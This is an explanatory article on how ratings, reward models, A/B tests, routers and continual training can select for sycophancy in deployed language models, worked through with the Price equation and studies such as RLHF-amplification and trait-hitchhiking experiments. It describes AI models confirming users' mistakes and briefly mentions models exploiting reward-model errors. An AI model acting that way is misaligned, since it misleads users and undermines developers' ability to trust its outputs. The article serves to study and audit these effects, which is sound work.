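# How human approval and automated evaluation select the behaviour of deployed AI models

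## What is selected, who selects it and what is passed on

A large language model is a program that continues text, and assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers write few of the model's habits down as rules and get most of them through selection. Raters compare responses, users give a thumbs-up, and automated tests produce scores. The responses and model versions that do best have more influence on the models people use next. Selection can make a habit more common even if nobody asked for it. It can also make bad habits rarer, which is usually why developers use it.

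Suppose a user tells an assistant that a price that rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent ends where it began. This is wrong, since a price of 100 would rise to 120 and then fall to 96. An assistant that gets this message a thousand times may correct the user most of the time and confirm the mistake in the rest of its replies. The share of confirmations is a trait, meaning a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour. Confirming the mistake is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Sycophancy is an unwanted trait, meaning one that the developer, the user on reflection or the public would reject if they saw it clearly.

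### Variation, choice and transmission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses the conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970 and reworded in 1978. In the 1978 wording, individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Offspring inherit fitness, the rate of survival and reproduction, in the 1970 wording, but they inherit the trait itself in the 1978 wording, which is better suited to studying a particular trait. The entry also compares nature to a breeder who decides which dogs or pigeons will reproduce. AI developers are more like the breeder than like nature because they choose on purpose, although the score they choose by may not measure what they want.

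*Evolutionary Pressures*, part of the online textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, applies the list to AI: models differ, later generations keep some of their traits through learning or direct copying, and the models that seem more useful get copied more. The textbook argues from this that natural selection will act on AI systems in general, which is a much broader claim than the price example requires.

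The assistant's replies in the example vary because, at each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and draws one. The same message can therefore get a correction one time and a confirmation the next. Two versions of the model will also differ in how often they confirm. If the assistant always corrected this user, a preference for confirmations could not make them more common, because there would be none to reward.

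Choice requires a selection signal, which is any score or choice that decides which responses, models or components get more use later. The evaluator is the person or program that supplies this signal. Approval means a favourable human response, such as a thumbs-up, a vote, an accepted edit or a return visit. If users approve confirmations more often than corrections, and their approval decides what gets more use, confirmations become more common. The selection effect is the change in a trait's frequency that this selection causes.

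The third condition is transmission, or how faithfully a trait passes from a chosen response or model to the next one. A user's thumbs-up has no effect on later models if it isn't stored.

People can prefer a trait and training can pass it on, yet the trait may still not spread. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that the parents with many offspring may not be the parents whose offspring resemble them. Suppose confirmations are popular with business customers, but the developer has promised not to train on their conversations. The confirmations that do reach the training data come from free accounts, whose users like them no better than corrections. Confirmations are popular overall, and training passes on what it receives, but their popularity has no effect on the next model. The Price equation, a covariance formula, accounts for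 both selection and transmission. The two can also cancel out. If approval raises the share of confirmations by exactly as much as a later training stage lowers it, the share stays constant even though selection continues, and it will start to rise if someone removes the later stage.

Anyone who examines a system therefore has to find out both whether the signal favours a trait and whether that trait persists. In the example of the mistaken price, they would check whether the people or programs that score the assistant rate confirmations higher than corrections, and then whether the next version, or a model that someone else builds from this one, confirms more often as a result.

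### Five points of choice

**Among sampled responses.** A developer can have the model write several responses to one message and show the user only the best. In best-of-N, a program draws N responses and keeps the one an evaluator scores highest. The evaluator is normally another model, because people are too slow to score every response. It may be a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of responses to predict which one people prefer. It may also be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare other models' responses, often against written criteria. A reward model's preferences come from its training comparisons, while an LLM judge's come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

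The model's weights stay the same. If the judge favours confirmations, the user with the mistaken price will see more of them, but the earlier mix of responses returns when the developer switches the judge off. The chosen response influences later replies in the same conversation, but it has no lasting effect beyond that conversation unless the developer saves the chosen responses as training data.

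**In a training update.** OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned to continue text and trains it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the weights makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. When the rating comes from a model of human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) calls that preference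 model a core piece of the process. The raters or users select the responses, together with the developer, who decides how much each signal counts. The update passes on the result through the model's weights, so a model that has shifted toward confirming mistaken prices may also confirm other mistakes.

Users can also supply the reward directly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.25, so a model that maximises the expected reward shows nothing when *p* is lower. Programmers decide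 which suggestions to accept, but Cursor set this threshold by choosing the reward values.

Users can supply a selection signal without pressing a rating button. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that trains on raw conversations, without a reward model or preference labels. A model often revises its behaviour well after reading the user's follow-up message, and the method uses that hindsight to train the model. A user who replies "no, you're wrong" to a correct sum has therefore supplied a selection signal, perhaps without knowing it.

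**In the release decision.** The variants are now whole candidate models, and the developer picks one to ship. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into a single candidate. It runs the candidate on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Experts also talk to the model at length, and safety tests can block a launch. The last check is an A/B test, in which the company gives two versions to random groups of users, so that a consistent difference between the groups can be attributed to the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, a review like this involves hundreds of signals. For its first Composer model, a coding agent, Cursor wanted a version that its own developers would choose every day, according to AI Engineer,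 a conference series that publishes notes on its talks.

Releasing a model passes on all its traits, including those nobody measured. If the candidate that writes better code also more often confirms incorrect prices, a team that compares only code will ship both traits. Cursor acknowledged such a gap when it announced Composer 2.5, saying that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well.

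A router is a program that decides which model or component handles each request. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) treats it as a layer separate from the models it picks among. Some routers choose before any model has answered. Others work as a cascade, which *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) describes as asking a cheaper model first and using its response to decide whether a stronger one is necessary. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router between a fast model and a slower one for harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the signals used to train this router continuously, including when users switched models, preference rates for responses and measured correctness. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model.

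A router sends more traffic to the model it favours. Suppose users tend to abandon a model that corrects their sums. A router that learns from switching will send messages containing sums to the other model, and users will have their sums confirmed more often, although neither model has changed. This can later affect the models' weights, because most of the next batch of user feedback will be about the model that received more traffic.

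**Reuse by others** means taking a model's weights, outputs, prompts, memories or tools into a later system. An outside developer makes the selection, and may consider cost and ability without ever asking how the model treats a mistaken user. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot. A model built from another's weights starts with all of that model's traits, and further training alters some of them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the new model inherits only what it learns from those outputs. If many of them confirm users' mistakes, the new model can learn to do the same. A developer who filters out those examples before training makes a further selection.

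### Within a training run and among finished models

During a training run, selection acts on single responses. A program scores large numbers of them, each update changes the weights slightly, and people read at most a sample. People then choose one whole model from a handful of finished candidates. These two kinds of selection can favour opposite behaviours. A reward model might give a low score to every response that confirms the mistaken price, but training might still produce two candidates that confirm it at different rates. If an A/B test shows that users return more often to the candidate that confirms it more, the developer might ship that one.

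The slower process also shapes the faster one by influencing what the next run tries to fix. AI Engineer's notes on a 2026 talk about Cursor describe an "outer loop" that runs from version to version. Cursor sorts the weaknesses that users report through ratings and comments, adds those its own engineers notice in daily use, and tries to address them in later versions. People seldom complain about a mistake that the assistant has just agreed with, so this loop could easily miss the confirmed price.

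### How often deployed models change

Most developers keep training separate from deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, however many of them approve of its answers. An assistant that recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file is looking up information, which does not change the weights either. Approval can affect the next version if the developer collects it and trains on it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model only every few months.

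Cursor updates its models much faster. At the time of Jain's post, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and collect the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from use of the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the weights, runs test suites to catch regressions and deploys the result if the tests look good. The cycle is kept short because training on responses from an older checkpoint is harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750 updates a year, though each presumably changes the model far less than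 a major release does.

The startup Trajectory sells a similar service to other companies. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reports that the startup retrains open models on failures from a client's daily use, such as conversations that a support assistant had to hand over to a human. An assistant that agrees with a mistaken customer may well avoid the handover. According to MediaPost, Trajectory updates the models weekly and aims to update them hourly or at every interaction.

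Even Composer's users talk to a fixed checkpoint for a few hours at a time, and each checkpoint is tested before release. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning during deployment, would remove the interval between training and release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that after six months it is no longer the model that evaluators tested. *Position* (2026) argues that conditions keep changing after release, so training a model once and then fixing it only postpones the problem. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticises developers for discarding what a model encounters in use, but adds that learning from it is difficult because the servers that do the training usually cannot reach the user's environment, and that environment seldom returns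 a numerical score. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet been achieved for frontier models, the most capable ones.

A shorter cycle leaves less time to notice a trait before it spreads. With a release every few months, a developer can count how often each candidate confirms the mistaken price before anyone relies on it. If the weights changed after every conversation, one user's approval in the morning could affect another user's reply from the model that afternoon, and the developer's last count would apply to a version no longer in use.

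## Calculating whether a signal favours a trait

The Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970, quantifies selection and transmission. If we know how common a trait is, how much more use its carriers get and how often it fails to pass on, we can use the equation to calculate whether a selection signal favours the trait, and by how much.

### The Price equation

Give each response a trait value *z*, such as 1 if it agrees with a mistaken user and 0 if it corrects them. Let *w* be the number of successors it leaves, meaning the later responses that descend from it, for instance through training data. Let Δ*z* be the average difference in the trait between those successors and the response itself. The equation is

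Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

where a bar or an E means an average over the responses at the start. In words, the change in a trait's mean equals its covariance with the number of successors, divided by the mean number of successors, plus a transmission term. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their separate averages, and it is positive if responses with the trait leave more successors than responses without it. The transmission term is the average change between a response and its successors, with more weight on responses that leave many.

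*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from these definitions alone. Each response counts in the next round in proportion to *w*/w̄, and its successors have the trait value *z* + Δ*z*. The new mean is E[*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)]/w̄, and subtracting the old mean leaves the two terms above. The covariance equals the variance of *z* multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line through a plot of *w* against *z*. For a yes-or-no trait found in a share *p* of responses, the slope is the average number of successors for responses with the trait minus the average for those without it, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If all responses have the same trait value, the variance is zero, so selection has no effect.

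### Approval over ten rounds

Suppose an assistant agrees with mistaken users in 20 per cent of its responses to them and corrects them in the rest. Users approve 60 per cent of the agreeing responses and 50 per cent of the correcting ones, and later use is proportional to approval. Average approval is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. The covariance between agreement and approval is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.016, and dividing it by 0.52 gives 0.031. The share of agreeing responses therefore rises by 3.1 percentage points, to 23.1 per cent.

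If approval rates stay the same, each round multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting responses by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.55 after ten rounds, which takes the share of agreeing responses from 20 per cent to about 61 per cent. A ten-point difference in approval is therefore enough to make an occasional fault the usual response, even though users still approve half of the corrections.

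If each round also converts 10 per cent of the agreeing responses into correcting ones, perhaps because a later training stage rewards accuracy, the transmission term in the first round is −0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1/0.52, or −2.3 points. This leaves a net rise of only 0.8 points. The share of agreeing responses settles at 40 per cent, where selection adds 4.4 points a round and conversion removes 4.4. For a conversion rate *c*, the share settles at 1 − 6*c*, which reaches zero when *c* is one sixth (16.7 per cent). At higher conversion rates, agreement dies out even though users continue to prefer it.

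| Agreeing responses converted per round | Share after 1 round | Share after 10 rounds | Eventual share | Eventual average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 61% | 100% | 60% |
| 10% | 20.8% | 27% | 40% | 54% |
| 20% | 18.5% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

With 20 per cent conversion, average approval falls from 52 to 50 per cent, even though selection favours approved responses in every round. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that the same can happen in lineages of AI systems, where average fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

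Transmission can easily outweigh selection when copying is imperfect. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. In one version, singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. Songs became simpler despite the steady preference for complex ones. Songs simplified in nearly the same way in two other versions, because learners preferred simple songs in one and through forgetting alone in the other. A decline in a trait therefore doesn't prove that the signal disfavours it. A developer can distinguish the effects of selection and transmission by comparing the trait's frequency in the selected data with its frequency in the resulting model.

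### Training against a reward

In reinforcement learning, a response's "number of successors" becomes the factor by which training changes its probability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates this factor for an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training maximises the model's expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probability distribution over responses differs from the base model's. A number β sets the optimisation strength, which is how far selection pushes behaviour toward high-scoring responses and away from the base model.

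The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If *g* is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for any other, the trait's rate on a given prompt changes by exactly

Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / E(e^(β*r*))

with both averages taken over the base model's responses. This is the selection term of the Price equation with e^(β*r*) as the number of successors. The transmission term is zero because the formula treats each response as a fixed text, and a text that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model writes it.

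When β is small, e^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately β Cov(*g*, *r*). For a yes-or-no trait, this is β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the gap between the average rewards of responses with and without the trait. An analyst can estimate this before training by sampling responses from the base model, labelling each for the trait and scoring it with the reward model. Suppose agreeing responses make up 20 per cent of the sample and all score 0.18 higher than the correcting ones. With β at 1, the approximation gives a rise of 2.9 percentage points, and the exact formula gives 3.0. The exact figure is close to the 3.1 points of one round in the approval example because e^0.18 is just under 1.2.

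Best-of-N has a formula of the same kind. The trait's rate changes by

*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1))

where *U* is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. Unlike the training formula, this describes the procedure exactly, provided that no two responses tie for the top score. Take *N* = 2, and suppose an agreeing response outscores a correcting one in 60 per cent of pairings. The share of agreeing responses rises from 20 to 23.2 per cent.

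An error that is the same for every response does not affect either formula. If a judge gives every response ten points too many, the ranking stays the same. Wahi (2026) concludes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the effect of an error depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. Wahi also cites a limit on how far best-of-*N* can move a model. The KL divergence from the base model is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 0.64 for *N* = 4 and 1.8 for *N* = 16. A small divergence does not guarantee safety, because a small change can concentrate probability on a fault that was already common.

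### Rare high scores and confident models

When optimisation is strong, the average reward gap can be a misleading guide to which behaviour is favoured, because e^(β*r*) gives enormous weight to the few highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show this with a counterexample, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99 per cent of correcting responses score 0 and an outstanding 1 per cent score 5. Correcting responses average only 0.05, so weak optimisation favours agreement. From a base of 20 per cent, agreement rises to 27 per cent at β = 0.5. It then falls to 21.5 per cent at β = 1 and to below 1 per cent at β = 2, because the outstanding corrections increasingly dominate.

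Best-of-N shows the same reversal as *N* grows. With these scores, the program returns an agreeing response 57 per cent of the time at *N* = 4 and 86 per cent at *N* = 16. At *N* = 100 it usually finds one of the outstanding corrections, and the figure falls to 45 per cent, then to about 2 per cent at *N* = 500. The opposite reversal is also possible, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. A developer should therefore check the gap at the optimisation strength they intend to use, with a sample large enough to catch rare scores. In this example, a sample of 64 correcting responses would miss the outstanding ones about half the time.

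The factor *p*(1 − *p*) explains why a model that is confident in its own answer shifts little. If the model agrees with a mistaken user in 1 per cent of its responses, a round that multiplies the ratio by 1.2 adds only 0.2 points, compared with 3.1 points from a start of 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the model's knowledge doesn't depend on the user's stance. That holds for a modest amount of optimisation, but thirty such rounds would take the share from 1 to about 71 per cent, so confidence delays the shift without preventing it. An audit should therefore include questions that are hard for the model, because its responses vary most there.

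### How rater bias enters the learned reward

Optimisation can amplify a reward gap but does not create one. In training from human feedback, the gap comes from raters' comparisons. Most reward models fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that one beats the other, which is the natural logarithm of its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing. If raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the reward model learns to score agreement 0.41 higher.

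Shapira and colleagues define the bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. They leave out comparisons between two agreeing responses, or two correcting ones, because raters' views about these cannot create a reward gap between the groups. They prove that the average reward gap equals the bias when comparisons are unlimited and preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive if the bias exceeds a bound that grows with the reward model's average error on pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. In their four-response example, where preferences do not fit the form, the bias is positive (0.316) but the learned gap is negative (−0.066).

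Raters can prefer a trait in most comparisons even when the learned reward disfavours it on average. Suppose 95 per cent of agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent, perhaps because they are grossly wrong, beat it once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 57 per cent of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.95 × 0.41 − 0.05 × 9.21, or about −0.08, so the learned reward favours correction on average. A developer who relied only on the 57 per cent figure would wrongly predict that weak optimisation increases agreement.

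This bias favours whatever the user believes, so a politically balanced dataset does not cancel it. If raters reward agreement with both left-wing and right-wing users, the reward model learns that agreement is good in both cases. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this because agreement can feel more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. From the second reason, they conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce a more sycophantic reward than independent raters will. They did not test this, but it matters for deployed models because users who give a thumbs-up are nearly always rating answers to their own questions.

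### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a test set in which the user holds a mistaken view, to find out how often real reward models favour agreement. The questions come from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which are collections of factual questions, and AQuA, a set of algebra problems. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are not sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

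For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored these with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion weights), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver-7B. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer, and similar across the three reward models despite their difference in size.

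On the other 60 to 70 per cent of prompts, the reward models favoured correction, so selection on these scores should make sycophancy rarer there. The researchers tested this by splitting the prompts by the sign of the gap and running best-of-N on responses from LLaMA3-SFT-v2. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. A different model had written the responses used to measure the gaps, so the prediction was tested on new responses.

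They also compared LLaMA3-SFT-v2 with a public version trained further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Sycophancy can rise overall even if most prompts favour correction, because the total depends on the size of each shift as well as its sign. If two thirds of prompts shifted down by one point and one third shifted up by five, average sycophancy would rise by one point. The PPO result is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because the researchers used a finished model, whose higher rate could have causes other than the gaps they measured.

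The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the 30 to 40 per cent figure. The study did not control for length or tone, and responses written under an instruction to be supportive may be warmer, shorter or less hedged than those written under an instruction to correct. Some of the measured preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for that style. The instructions also fixed the mix of supportive and corrective responses at half and half, so the figure gives the share of prompts on which the reward favours agreement, not how much agreement a model trained on that reward would show.

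### Traits that accompany a rewarded one

The style problem is one case of a more general problem, which is that the covariance in the Price equation reflects any association between a trait and success, whether or not the trait causes the success. Suppose users approve 65 per cent of short responses and 45 per cent of long ones, and do not care whether a response agrees with them. If three quarters of agreeing responses are short and three quarters of correcting ones are long, users will approve 60 per cent of agreeing responses and 50 per cent of correcting ones. These are the same rates as in the earlier example, so agreement again rises from 20 to 23.1 per cent in one round.

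Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues first built a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, and a separate trait was more or less common among high-quality responses. The trait still became more common when it was positively associated with quality, and less common when the association was negative.

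They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in the control runs, each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question, and they repeated every condition three times.

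Afterwards they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or were absent, the suggestion had almost no effect on the final model's answers. This is probably because a guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so copying a suggestion is better than guessing only if the suggestion is right more often than that. A covariance calculated from the model's responses before and after each update, and summed over the run, matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.033 on average.

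In the arithmetic experiment, deference to the user spread even though the checker made no mistakes, because deferring led to correct answers on the training questions. It became a fault only when the user's suggestions were wrong. This result qualifies a claim by Shapira and colleagues, who treat a biased reward in a task with checkable answers as a fault in the checker, since a correct checker should distinguish good outcomes from bad. An audit of the reward alone would have missed the problem, so it also has to cover the prompts on which the model earns the reward.

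An analyst can separate a trait that users reward from one that accompanies it by comparing responses that differ in only one of the two. In the example with short and long responses, agreeing and correcting responses of the same length get the same approval, so users are rewarding short responses rather than agreement. Teaching the model to write shorter corrections would therefore remove the selection for agreement, whereas a penalty on agreement, which Shapira and colleagues derive from their formula, would leave users' preference for short responses in place. The distinction also affects the forecast. If the approval rates for short and long responses stay fixed, agreement reaches 41 per cent after ten rounds instead of 61 per cent, because it stops gaining once nearly all responses are short.

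### Why one round does not settle the next

The same first-round figures can therefore lead to different outcomes. Some critics call the Price equation empty for this reason. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who, when asked how the team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity, true of any change, and that a prediction needs further assumptions about the mechanism. He values it because it defines selection and separates it from everything else that changes a population. An AI developer can therefore use the equation to account for a change, but can forecast with it only if someone supplies the future values of approval and transmission. The figure of 61 per cent rests on the assumption that both stay fixed for ten rounds.

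The association between agreement and approval may well change as agreement spreads. Users who meet more agreement may get tired of it, or may come to expect it and punish corrections more. If approval of agreeing responses fell to 50 per cent, agreement would stop spreading at whatever share it had reached. Associations inside a model change too. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems and followed 15 internal features, which are patterns in the model's activity that another program had extracted. Generally, features associated with reward at the start became stronger and those with a negative association became weaker. Most of this happened in the first three to five of 20 updates, while the model's accuracy continued to improve. The Price calculation closely tracked the change at each update (a correlation of 0.98), but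 it used the actual probabilities before and after that update, which nobody has in advance.

Chance also matters when there are few candidates, as in a release decision. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, points out that the original equation is exact only once every individual's number of descendants is known. In his example, one type is equally likely to leave zero or one descendant, and the other is equally likely to leave one or two. In a very large population split evenly between them, the share of the more successful type rises by 25 percentage points in one generation. With one individual of each type, the expected rise is 29 points, but the actual rise can range from zero to 50. A developer who picks one of two finished models can therefore get a large change in a trait that the selection signal hardly favours.

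The training theorems also assume a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and a language model that reaches the mathematical optimum. Actual training uses limited data and usually stops short of that optimum. Shapira and colleagues warn that errors in the reward model, or a language model that learns to exploit them, could alter the predicted effect. The practical answer to all of these problems is to measure repeatedly. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits alongside the reward throughout training, not only in the final checkpoint. Developers can then recalculate the covariance from the current model's own responses each time, instead of relying on an early estimate that may be out of date.

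## Testing what human approval rewards

The forecasts so far started from given user approval rates. A developer has to measure those rates, and the result depends on which human signal the developer collects, because each kind comes from different people at a different moment.

### Five kinds of human signal

| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
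| Paid comparison | Which response looks better under written instructions | Hired raters, often judging someone else's question | Minutes | Whether the answer helped the person who asked |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Satisfaction with a response or a conversation | Users who choose to press the button | Seconds to minutes | Everyone else's view, and how another response would have done |
| Side-by-side vote | Which of two responses the user likes more | Usually the person who asked | As soon as they have read both | Errors that neither response makes obvious |
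| Accepted or rejected edit | Whether a suggestion looks usable | People in the middle of their work | Seconds | Faults that appear later |
| Return visit | Whether someone uses the product again | Every user | Days or weeks | Why they came back |

A return visit happens late enough that it can reflect what followed the conversation, but a user may come back because the advice worked, out of habit, or because they enjoyed the flattery. Data on accepted edits cover nearly everyone who sees a suggestion, whereas only some users give a thumbs-up. But users decide quickly whether to accept an edit. If a programmer accepts one and deletes it ten minutes later, the log still contains an approval unless the developer also checks whether the edit was kept.

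### Building matched responses

To find out whether a signal favours a trait, a developer can write pairs of responses that differ only in that trait and ask the usual raters or users to judge them. In the price example, one response would confirm the user's mistake and the other would correct it, in the same tone and at about the same length. Matching tone and length removes the doubt about style that affects Shapira and colleagues' figures. The raters should have their usual interface and instructions, and no more time than usual.

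The test should include users who are right, because agreeing with them is not sycophancy. Suppose it produces these approval rates, with equal numbers of responses in each cell:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response agrees | 75% | 60% |
| Response disagrees | 25% | 50% |

Overall, users approve accurate responses more often than inaccurate ones (62.5 per cent against 42.5 per cent). But mistaken users approve responses that confirm their mistake ten percentage points more often than responses that correct it. A developer who checked only whether approved responses tend to be correct would miss this.

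The test does not have to be large. If raters choose the agreeing response in 60 per cent of pairs, about 200 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each person instead rates one response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, detecting a difference between approval rates of 60 and 50 per cent takes about 390 ratings of each version. Both figures assume independent judgements, so 200 votes on variations of one question would not be enough.

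Someone other than the raters must establish which response was better. Arithmetic is enough for the price example, but a medical question may need experts with no time limit, and personal advice may need information about what happened afterwards.

### Agreement in paid comparisons and votes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the best-known early evidence that raters reward agreement. They analysed comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, described each pair of responses with 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response raters chose. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in held-out data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion weights. Other things being equal, raters preferred the response that matched the user's beliefs. This result alone does not show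 whether raters preferred agreement when the user was mistaken.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this separation in three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, who picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An LLM judge labelled whether each user's claim was valid and scored how far each response agreed with it. The judge matched human labels on about 92 and 93 per cent of examples in two checks.

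The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
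| Unsupported, about the user themselves | too few | too few | −7.7 |

The clearest evidence here that people can penalise flattery comes from the Community Alignment dataset. Its annotators marked down responses that endorsed users' unsupported claims about themselves and, slightly, those that endorsed invalid moral claims. In the other two datasets, raters often rewarded agreement whether or not it was warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, but they warn that a model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

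The preference for the more agreeable response looks less weak when ties are excluded, as they are in Shapira and colleagues' measure of bias. Both responses were equally agreeable in 40 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 70 per cent in Community Alignment. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable response 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. The 59 per cent figure is close to the 60 per cent in the earlier calculation, although it includes cases in which the user was right, and the responses also differed in other ways.

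The results partly fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward sycophancy more when they rate answers to their own questions. On invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's visitors and only 3.4 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Over all claims, however, the gap was slightly larger among the crowdworkers. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of rating answers to one's own questions.

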